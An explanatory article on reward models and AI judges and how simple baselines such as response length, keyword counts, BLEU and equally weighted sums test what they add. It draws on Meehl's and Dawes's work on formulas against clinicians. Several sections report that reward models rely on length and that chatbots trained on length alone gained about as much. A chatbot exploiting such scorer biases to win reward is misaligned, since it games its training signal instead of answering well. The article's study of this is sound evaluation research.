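# Simple baselines as checks on reward models and AI judges

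## What are reward models, AI judges and simple baselines?

Reward models and AI judges are programs that grade text in place of people. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need far more grades than people can supply, because training a chatbot or comparing it with a rival means scoring many thousands of responses. So they train or prompt another language model to do the grading. A simple baseline instead grades text with a rule that anyone can understand and apply by hand, such as counting words. Developers can run this rule on the same texts, using far less computing than the language model needs, to find out what the model adds.

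### Preference pairs and reward models

Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the better response. The label usually comes from a paid annotator, but it can also come from another language model or an automatic check of the answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs.

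A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. To build one, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal state into a score, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Nobody supplies the right score for any response. The labels say only which of two responses won, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects those wins to scores:

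P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the preferred response. The penalty is 0.13 when the preferred response leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on its training.

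The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the result. A score of 4.2 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt. For this reason, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality and recommends testing on pairs held back from training.

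The formula has no term for quality either. If annotators mostly chose the longer answer, a model that learned to count words would also lower its penalty.

### AI judges

An AI judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade answers, so it needs no preference pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the forms still in use. In the pairwise form, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks one or declares a tie. In the scoring form, it sees one answer and scores it. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge writes out its reasoning, then gives a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Either form can include a reference answer to check against or a rubric, which is a list of written criteria.

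In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while scoring answers one at a time can miss small differences between them. Pairwise judges are also sensitive to which answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues asked each judge twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win only when both verdicts agreed. Their strongest judge, GPT-4, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans matched one another.

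Both kinds of scorer have several uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses of reward models, including filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, in which a system writes N responses and keeps the one with the top score. AI judges rank chatbots on public benchmarks and mark students' work, and they are now used in training too. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 was trained partly with a "generative reward model", in effect a judge used as a reward model, on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

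How much a scorer's biases matter depends on what it is used for. A judge that overrates long answers will misplace some systems on a leaderboard, while a reward model with the same bias will push a chatbot towards writing long answers to everything.

### Measuring a scorer

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the scorer ranks the preferred response higher. InstructGPT's reward models got 72.4% on the choices of annotators whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% on those of other annotators. Guessing gives 50% with two responses and 25% on RewardBench 2, where the scorer has to pick the best of four. Studies differ in how they treat ties and in whose preferences they use as labels. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts a predicted tie as correct only where the experts also had a tie. Some of the benchmarks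 in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) take their labels from GPT-4, so accuracy on them measures agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

AUC suits labels such as correct and incorrect, and it doesn't require a pass mark. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.9 means this happens nine times in ten, and random guessing gives 0.5.

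Correlation with human scores can be used when people gave marks, not just choices. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), a judge and an expert both marked answers from 0 to 5, and their marks correlated at 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. They gave the same mark only 55% of the time. Marks can correlate highly without matching, since a judge that always marked one point too high would still correlate perfectly.

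Win rate measures the systems being compared, not the scorer. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's output to that of the older GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, so its win rate was 85%. Win rate, too, depends on how ties are counted. In one test in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a version of the model that searched the web in several steps won 102 of 168 comparisons against a simpler search method, lost 33 and tied 33. Its win rate was 60.7%, or 75.6% with the ties left out.

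### The simple baselines, from the crudest up

The simplest baseline is random guessing, and the next simplest is a constant output, such as always picking the first response or marking every answer wrong. A constant baseline is worth checking even though it looks trivial. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) ran an open judging model on HaluEval, a test of detecting made-up facts in responses, and the model gave every item the same label. Its accuracy was 58.1%, which is significantly better than a coin toss but exactly equal to the constant baseline.

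Constant baselines do even better when one label is much more common than the other. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three language models mark 996 short answers to science questions. Their error counts imply that only 250 of the answers were correct, so a grader that marked every answer "incorrect" would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 69.4% for their word-overlap baseline. Word overlap has the higher AUC, 0.741 against 0.5, because a constant grader cannot rank one answer above another.

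A length baseline picks either the longer response in every pair or the shorter one. On RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs, Nandakishore found that picking the longer response was right only 44.1% of the time, so picking the shorter one would have been right about 56% of the time. Choosing between these rules after looking at the labels fits the baseline slightly to those labels, so the choice ought to be made on other data.

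A keyword count measures how often words or phrases from a fixed list appear in a response. The list might include "because" and "for example" as rough signs of explanation. Like length, the count uses only the response, as long as the list doesn't come from the answer key.

Word overlap needs an answer key. Suppose the reference answer to a question about how plants feed is "plants make food from sunlight", and a student writes "plants get food from soil". Three of the reference's five words appear in the student's answer, a coverage of 60%. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses this measure. Zhao and Li used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two texts combined, giving three out of seven, or 43%. The student's answer is wrong but scores well on both measures,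 while a correct answer such as "leaves turn light into sugar" would score zero.

Whether a baseline sees a reference answer decides which comparisons are fair. In Zhao and Li's data, length alone had an AUC of 0.585, and the language models reached between 0.872 and 0.909. But the language models had the reference answer in front of them. Their proper opponent is word overlap at 0.741, and the gap is a good deal smaller, though still large. For open-ended chat there is usually no reference answer at all, which leaves mainly the baselines that look at the response alone. (Partial-input baselines are a separate idea: they withhold something the task should require, as when Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, predicted verdicts from the rubric without the response.)

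A unit-weighted sum combines several features by measuring each in standard deviations above or below its average, so that all are on a common scale, then giving each a plus or minus sign and adding them. If length and keywords get a plus sign and spelling mistakes a minus sign, a response one standard deviation above average on length, half a standard deviation above on keywords and two above on spelling mistakes scores 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5. The weights aren't fitted to data, but for statistical reasons this hurts performance less than one might expect.

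A fitted linear model learns its weights from labelled examples. Zhao and Li fitted one to five features (word count, length relative to the reference, and three measures of overlap) and got an AUC of 0.756, barely above the best single feature. With preference pairs, the natural way to fit such a model is to put its weighted sum in place of r in the Bradley-Terry formula and minimise the same penalty. A reward model and a fitted linear baseline can therefore share a training objective. The difference is that the baseline adds up a few named features, while the reward model adds up thousands of internal values that nobody can read directly.

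### Five pairs, three scorers

The following pairs are invented. Each cell gives the preferred response's value first and the other response's second. The keywords are "because", "first" and "for example".

| Prompt | Words | Keywords | Reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | 80 / 45 | 2 / 1 | 1.9 / 0.4 |
| How do I descale a kettle? | 120 / 60 | 1 / 0 | 0.8 / −0.3 |
| What is 15% of 80? | 6 / 70 | 0 / 2 | 1.1 / 0.6 |
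| Summarise this memo | 95 / 50 | 1 / 1 | 0.2 / 0.9 |
| Explain compound interest | 150 / 90 | 3 / 1 | 2.3 / 1.0 |

"Longer wins" gets four of the five right, for an accuracy of 80%. It fails on the arithmetic question, where the preferred answer was shorter. The keyword count gets three right and one wrong, and ties on the memo. The tie counts as half a point, so its accuracy is 70%. The reward model fails only on the memo, so its accuracy is 80%, the same as "longer wins".

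The reward model and the length baseline both score 80%, but they fail on different pairs, so their equal accuracy doesn't show that the reward model adds nothing. The reward model got the arithmetic question right, where length is no help, and got the memo wrong, where length would have been enough. Only pairs on which two scorers disagree can distinguish them, and here there are two, one favoring each scorer. If the reward model had instead failed on the arithmetic question, as the length baseline did, and got the memo right, it would have the same accuracy but might only be counting words.

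The other question is whether the test set can distinguish a good judge from a simple baseline. Five pairs are too few, because someone tossing a coin would get at least four right nearly one time in five. More pairs would fix that, but they wouldn't help if the preferred response were always the longer one. Even with ten thousand such pairs, a flawless judge and a baseline that picks the longer response would both score 100%.

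Disagreement among annotators also limits how well a scorer can do. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so its reward model's 72.4% accuracy looks much better against that figure than against 100%. A scorer can exceed the agreement rate between two annotators, because one that always sided with the majority would match individual annotators more often than they match each other (about 84% of the time, if every pair of responses were equally contentious). A trained scorer can therefore show its worth only between the best simple baseline and roughly that level, and on some tests this range is narrow.

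## Why can an equally weighted sum of a few features do so well?

A unit-weighted sum can be a strong baseline for a trained scorer, even though its weights are not fitted to the outcomes it is meant to predict. Clinical psychologists once underestimated formulas in general. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) recalled that after the Second World War they treated a statistical formula as a minimum, against which they could measure what an experienced clinician added. According to Dawes, they soon found that the formula was instead an upper limit on how well clinicians did.

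### Clinicians against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early evidence in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He called a prediction clinical when a person weighs the facts in their head and statistical when a formula or table combines them. The facts could be anything, including a clinician's own observations, as long as someone had put them in a form the formula could use.

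One of Meehl's cases was Theodore Sarbin's study of 162 university freshmen. A clerk predicted their grades by putting high school rank and an aptitude score into an equation whose weights came from an earlier group of students. Five counsellors made their own predictions using the same two numbers, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The counsellors' predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, and the equation's at 0.45 and 0.70.

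The oldest comparison used a unit-weighted sum. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, such as age, type of crime and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. By Meehl's account, 76% of the tally's predictions of success and 69% of its predictions of failure were correct. One prison psychiatrist was correct on 85% of predicted successes and 30% of predicted failures, and another on 80% and 51%, and both had left out the cases they found doubtful. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that, with a cut-off of ten favourable facts, the tally was correct on 86% and 51%, at least as good as either psychiatrist on both measures.

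Meehl had between 16 and 20 studies comparing a formula's predictions with a clinician's, depending on how strictly one counted, and in all but one the formula did about as well or better. According to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl thought it was too early for a sweeping generalisation because nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis.

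Later evidence mostly removed that worry. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, broke down the results of the 136 studies: 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician. A study counted as favouring one side only if the difference was at least about as large as 60% against 50% correct. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula.

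This is strong evidence for formulas over informal judgement, but not for equal weights, because the 136 studies include every kind of formula. Grove and Meehl reported that equations with fitted weights did best and that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well. But raw scores are a poor test of equal weighting because they aren't on a common scale. If you add admission test scores in the hundreds to grade averages between 3 and 4, the total is almost entirely the test score.

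Recht argues that a person with the same facts as a formula, or more, loses to it almost entirely because of how predictions are scored. Suppose that 70% of applicants with identical records go on to do well. Anyone who sees only the record can do no better, on average, than to predict success for all of them, and someone who varies the prediction among identical applicants will usually do worse. The best statistical rule predicts the more common outcome for every such group, so a person can beat it only by seeing something that the record leaves out. This argument applies only to the best possible rule, so it doesn't explain how a rule as crude as Burgess's tally comes close to it.

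### The model of a judge that beats the judge

The explanation came from studies of expert predictions. Researchers asked an expert to predict the outcomes of many cases, fitted a weighted sum of the features to those predictions, and then used the sum in place of the expert. The sum usually predicted the outcomes better than the expert had, even though the fitting never used the real outcomes.

In one study, 80 psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of 90 others from ten measures, and a model of each student's judgments predicted the grades better than the student did. The same was true for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell psychosis from neurosis using a personality questionnaire.

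Dawes first thought that a weighted sum fitted to a judge's decisions does well because it keeps the judge's principles and drops the noise. A judge may weigh aptitude and past grades sensibly but also get tired or be swayed by the last few applications, while the fitted sum applies the same weights every time. Dawes then wondered whether the judge's weights mattered at all, and had an assistant build 10,000 models for each data set with sensibly chosen signs but otherwise random weights. Dawes wrote "I was wrong" about the first explanation, because these models did about as well as those fitted to the experts' judgments.

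*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports fuller results from five comparisons. An "improper" model is one whose weights aren't fitted to the outcome. The numbers are correlations with the true outcome, averaged over judges or random models where there are many.

| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
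|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (861 patients, 11 features) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, Illinois judges (90 students, 10 features) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges (same students) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon (111 students, 3 features) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of drawn ellipses (3 features) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

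Equal weights predicted better than the judge and the model of the judge every time. They also beat fitted weights on the student data, but on the psychiatric data they reached only three quarters of the correlation that fitted weights achieved. The Oregon ratings are weaker evidence than the others because the admissions committee's figure of 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students.

The random models are as consistent as the models of the judges, so their success doesn't show that noise is harmless. Comparing the two kinds of model isolates the effect of the weights, and suggests that the experts' weights held little of value beyond their signs. The models did better than the judges because they applied their weights the same way every time, and almost any sensible weights were enough.

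### The arithmetic of equal weights

Measure each feature in standard deviations, as before, with its sign set so that higher values go with better outcomes. Call the correlation of each feature with the outcome its validity, r. Let R be the table of correlations among the features, with ones on the diagonal. Then:

correlation of the equal-weight sum with the outcome = (sum of r) / √(sum of all entries of R)

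The top of the fraction measures how closely the sum moves with the outcome, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the sum. Features that overlap heavily make the bottom larger, which is why a fourth measure of much the same thing adds little. The best possible weights are R⁻¹r, and they reach:

best correlation = √(r′ R⁻¹ r)

If three features have validities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and each pair has a correlation of 0.3, the validities add up to 0.9 and the entries of R add up to 4.8 (three ones and six entries of 0.3). Equal weights therefore give a correlation of 0.9 / √4.8 = 0.41. The best weights are about 0.33, 0.19 and 0.04. They give the first feature more than seven times the weight of the third, but raise the correlation only to 0.44.

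That gap is even smaller when measured as pairwise accuracy, the share of randomly chosen pairs ranked correctly. If the scores and outcomes follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.41 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 63.5% and 0.44 to about 64.7%, so very wrong weights lower accuracy by only roughly one percentage point.

An equally weighted sum can do well because different weighted sums of the same features are highly correlated. Dawes compares X + 2Y with 2X + Y. The two formulas give the larger weight to different features, but their outputs correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated, and at 0.89 when X and Y correlate at 0.3. In the worked example, the equal-weight sum correlates at 0.92 with the best sum, so its correlation with the target is 0.92 × 0.44, or 0.41, compared with 0.44 for the best sum. Decision theorists use the term "flat maximum" when accuracy barely changes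 as the weights move near their best values.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to put a general number on the loss. With a single feature, the variance lost by using the wrong weight is the square of the error, so if the right weight is 0.9, anything from 0.8 to 1.0 costs at most 1%. With k uncorrelated features whose true weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, giving each of them 0.5 costs k/48 of the variance on average. (Wainer printed k/96, because the averaging left out a factor of two.)

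A loss of two per cent per feature can be a large share of what the features explain, so Wainer's conclusion that equal weights bring "almost no loss in accuracy" is too strong. Wainer noted that the same result holds for any range of weights half a unit wide. If the true weights run from 0 to 0.5, the k features together explain only k/12 of the variance, so a loss of k/48 is a quarter of what they could explain. Equal weights therefore do much less well when some features are nearly useless than when all of them are useful.

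### When do fitted weights pay?

So far, we have assumed that the best weights are known exactly. In practice, we have to estimate them from a sample, and the estimates reflect chance patterns in that sample. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated from data.

Fitting k weights to n cases lowers the squared correlation on new cases by roughly (k − 1)(1 − B²)/n, where B is the best achievable correlation. In the worked example, this loss is 1.6/n, while equal weights lower the squared correlation by 0.029 at any sample size. The two losses are equal at about 56 cases, or 19 per feature. With fewer labelled cases, the equally weighted sum should usually predict better than the fitted one.

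This agrees with Dawes's 1979 article, which put the point where fitted weights start to do better than equal weights at 15 or 20 cases per feature. It also fits the table above, where equal weights did better in the Illinois study, with nine students per feature, and fitted weights did better in the psychiatric study, with 78 patients per feature.

The advice later became much more extreme. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, drew small samples from large real and synthetic data sets, estimated weights from each sample, and tested them on the whole data set. They concluded that fitted weights need more than 100 cases per feature unless prediction error is unusually small (quoted in *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"*, 2018). Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, partly repeated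 the simulations with settings meant to be more typical of social science, but concluded that researchers should keep using ordinary regression except in the rare case where they know a good deal about the relationships beforehand.

Both can be right about their own simulations, because the crossover depends heavily on how unequal the true weights are. If the validities in the worked example change from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.35, 0.3 and 0.25, equal weights still reach 0.41, but the best weights reach only 0.42, and the crossover moves from 19 cases per feature to about 77. No single number of cases per feature is right for every problem, so it makes sense to run both sums on held-out data.

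The small-sample argument applies less to AI scorers, because ten thousand preference pairs are enough to estimate three weights almost perfectly. With that much data, only the flat maximum can explain why a unit-weighted sum does about as well as a fitted one. The small-sample argument matters more in narrow fields, where experts may have labelled only fifty answers.

### Where equal weights fail

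Each feature must have the right sign. In the worked example, giving only the weakest feature a minus instead of a plus lowers the correlation from 0.41 to 0.32, and doing this to only the strongest lowers it to 0.06. Wainer advised discarding any feature whose direction is unknown. That advice is awkward for text because even the sign of length is unsettled. In Nandakishore's RewardBench test, "shorter wins" was a better rule than "longer wins."

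Equal weights also give too little weight to a feature that is much better than the rest. With validities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum reaches 0.41, but the first feature alone reaches 0.50 and the best weights 0.53. In a real case reported by Dawes, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and got 74% right on average. Linear models of their judgments got 72%, a rare case of such models doing worse than the judges themselves. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, got 80%. A report that tests only an equally weighted sum may therefore miss the strongest simple baseline, which could be a single feature from that sum.

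Interactions between features hurt an equally weighted sum less than one might expect. The value of each ellipse in the table was the sum of the pairwise products of its size, eccentricity and greyness, and plain addition still reached 0.97. Addition works there because increasing any one feature always raises the value, whatever the others are. It fails when a feature raises the value in some cases and lowers it in others. For example, if extra length improves explanations but worsens answers to arithmetic questions, the effects can cancel over an even mixture of the two, and length gets a validity near zero even though it matters in every case.

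People may also know facts that the formula leaves out. Meehl's example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A clinician who knows about the leg will predict a night at home, while a formula based on past Fridays will still predict the cinema. Meehl accepted that people can spot such exceptions, but insisted on counting how often they are right when they overrule the formula. The evidence is discouraging. Sarbin's counsellors interviewed every student and still predicted no better than a formula using two numbers. In another study Meehl described, counsellors who saw the formula's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was only borderline significant.

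### What changes when the cases are texts

A reward model is a statistical rule, with weights fitted to many past choices and applied the same way every time, unlike the clinician in Meehl's contest. These results therefore don't predict that word counts will match reward models. Comparing a reward model with a unit-weighted sum is closer to the dispute between fitted and equal weights, but the reward model has far more data than Dana and Dawes had in mind, and it takes the whole response as input, while the sum uses only a few numbers. An AI judge prompted to give an overall verdict is more like a clinician. Its verdicts can shift with the order of the answers, so a consistent rule may have an advantage over it.

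The larger difference is where the features come from. Dawes relied on people to choose them. The trick, as he and Bernard Corrigan put it in earlier work, is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add", and people are good at the first part. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival once a regression combined them.

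Denver's police department chose a new bullet in much the same way. Officials and campaigners had been arguing over particular bullets until two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked policymakers what a bullet should do. The policymakers gave three main aims: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on these aims, and the researchers weighted the aims equally because nobody could agree on the weights. The chosen bullet stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them. Adding up the ratings took no skill, but someone had to name the aims and experts had to be able to measure them.

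Grades and test scores also reflect much of the judging already done. An undergraduate average summarises several years of marking by many teachers, so a sum that includes it makes use of their judgement. A word count is easy to compute but reflects no one's judgement of the answer, and a reader usually has to work out whether the answer is correct or deals with the question. A false sentence in a long, well-organised answer is a broken-leg case, a single fact that should override the formula's prediction, and counting words or headings won't detect it.

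A person could rate each answer for accuracy and completeness and add the ratings with equal weight. A rubric for an AI judge does the same with ratings from a language model, though its weights may be learned instead of equal. Either method may work well, but most of the difficulty is in producing the ratings, and a sum that needs an expert or a large model for its inputs is no longer a simple baseline.

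## Do reward models beat response length and word overlap?

Reward models are better than a word count at picking the response that people preferred. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that reward models led by 6 to 17 percentage points on three sets of preference pairs. But they also trained chatbots with response length as the only reward, and AI judges rated these as improving about as much as chatbots trained on a reward model. Later researchers tried word overlap as a reward, with mixed results. In one comparison on contest maths, most of the reward models did worse than a vote among the candidate answers.

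### Length against reward models in 2023

The three sets of pairs got their labels in different ways. In WebGPT, people chose between two long answers to a general question. In Stack, which comes from StackExchange's technical forums, the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the one meant to be worse, and nobody judged the pairs.

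For each set, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model from LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They compared it with a rule that always picks the longer response. They also measured the correlation between reward and length across eight responses to the same prompt, then averaged it over many prompts.

| Pairs | Longer wins | Reward model | Correlation of reward with length |
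|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The reward model is more accurate in every comparison, and even the smallest gap is too large to be luck, since the WebGPT test had about 1,600 pairs. But that is a small improvement for a model with 7 billion parameters. The length rule's gain over the 50% accuracy of guessing is between 44% and 50% as large as the reward model's.

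A chatbot trained directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, can also serve as a scorer. Singhal and colleagues tried this method, called direct preference optimisation, and the scorers got 78% on RLCD, 62% on Stack and 57% on WebGPT, where counting words does about as well.

To find out why the reward model relied on length, Singhal and colleagues tracked how much higher it scored the preferred response than the other one in each training pair over several rounds of training. For most pairs, the difference stayed close to zero, so the model learned little from them. When it scored one response much higher, that response was usually the longer one, whether or not it was the preferred one. They suspect that a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer response was preferred, had an outsized effect on training.

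A larger reward model, built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, was only slightly more accurate. Changing the kind of preference made more difference. A reward model trained to recognise harmless responses gave slightly higher scores to shorter ones, with a correlation of about −0.3 between length and score, perhaps because refusals are short and safe. So the surface patterns a reward model learns depend on its training labels, and they don't have to include a preference for longer responses.

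### Training a chatbot on length alone

A reward model's accuracy on pairs matters less than its effect on a chatbot trained on its scores. Singhal and colleagues trained chatbots with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that penalises the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point. Training on the reward models made responses longer on all three datasets, with the average rising from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

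Training raised both the reward and the length of responses. To test whether length alone explained the higher reward, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That share was 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD.

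The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because few WebGPT responses after training were as short as those before it, which leaves little to compare within each length bin. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%, so length still accounts for most of the gain. On Stack, the starting responses were already close to the maximum length, so the chatbot had less room to gain reward by writing more.

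Singhal and colleagues then threw the reward model away and used this instead:

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

Here len(y) is the length of response y in tokens and L is a target length, which they set at 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, a response of 100 tokens scores 0.64, one of 156 scores 1 and one of 200 scores 0.72. The formula ignores content, so any response of 156 tokens would score 1, even a meaningless one.

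They compared each trained chatbot with the starting chatbot on 500 prompts. As a control, they also sampled eight responses to each prompt from the starting chatbot and used the longest in the same comparison. The table gives the win rate over the starting chatbot, with the average response length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
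| Trained on length | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Trained on length, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons, each win rate could easily be off by four points, so the first two rows are level.

The longest of eight responses did well on Stack, but on WebGPT and RLCD it did no better than an ordinary response, even though it was longer than what the length-trained chatbot wrote. So the judges weren't simply rewarding length, and training on length must have changed something else about the responses. Singhal and colleagues guess that the drift penalty caused the improvement. Padding and repetition are improbable text for the starting chatbot, so they incur a large penalty, and the chatbot can reach the target length with a smaller penalty by adding more description. The results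 without the penalty fit this explanation on WebGPT and RLCD, but not on Stack.

If they're right, the length reward worked partly because the large language model could already write sensible answers. The reward simply favored longer text, and the model supplied the content. The result still reflects poorly on the reward model, which had the same advantage and did no better.

The experiment's weak point is that no people judged the responses. The win rates come from AlpacaFarm, which simulates human annotators by prompting OpenAI's models in 12 different ways, and Singhal and colleagues warn that it may favour longer responses. Such a bias would raise the win rates for both kinds of training and could hide a real advantage of the reward model. Singhal and colleagues also compared each trained chatbot only with the starting one, so the length-trained and reward-trained chatbots were never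 compared directly. The experiment therefore found no advantage for the reward model, but it doesn't rule one out.

### What happens when length stops being informative?

One way to measure how much a reward model learns besides length is to train it on data where length doesn't predict which response is preferred. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the longer response won half the time at every size of length difference. They also tried adding examples that paired a prompt's rejected response with a good response to a different prompt, and labelled the rejected response as preferred. Length doesn't help on these examples, because the only thing wrong with the losing response is that it answers a different prompt.

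| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| With mismatched pairs added | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |

The percentages are accuracies and the figures in brackets are correlations with length. On WebGPT, the reward model was barely more accurate than chance after balancing. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable, because balancing also shrinks the training set and the test pairs still favoured longer responses. The balanced Stack model did better, with 61.9% accuracy and almost no correlation with length, so it had learned something about good answers besides their length. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation with length.

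Adding mismatched pairs halved the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT without reducing accuracy. Much of the original model's reliance on length was therefore unnecessary for that accuracy.

Neither change reliably produced better chatbots. On Stack, the chatbot trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter responses than it had before training, averaging 148 tokens. It still won 57% of comparisons with the chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model, but the equivalent chatbot on RLCD won 44%. With mismatched pairs, the win rates were 49% on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 44% on RLCD. Researchers have since proposed many other methods for removing length effects.

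### Word overlap with a good answer

Word overlap makes use of a reference answer, which length ignores. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested BLEU, a measure that researchers devised in 2002 for grading machine translation:

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

Here p₁ is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference answer, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. The weights w are normally a quarter each. A repeated phrase counts only as often as it appears in the reference, so writing "the the the" doesn't raise the score. The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the response is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference's length and c is the response's. If the response is half as long as the reference, the penalty multiplies its score by 0.37.

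In the earlier example, the reference is "plants make food from sunlight" and the wrong answer is "plants get food from soil". Three of the answer's five words match the reference, as does one of its four word pairs ("food from"), but none of its longer sequences do. A score based only on single words and pairs would be √(0.6 × 0.25) = 0.39. The full score has four terms, for sequences of one to four words, and a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero, so Chang and colleagues used a smoothed version that avoids zeros. When there are several references, a sequence can match any of them.

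They tested BLEU on 889 comparisons, excluding ties, from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' answers. The comparisons had no reference answers, so they had other language models write some. They compared BLEU with the length rule and two Skywork reward models, one with 8 billion parameters that ranked 11th on RewardBench and one with 27 billion that ranked 4th.

| Scorer | Agreement with users |
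|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Longer wins | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 76.7% |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 77.6% |

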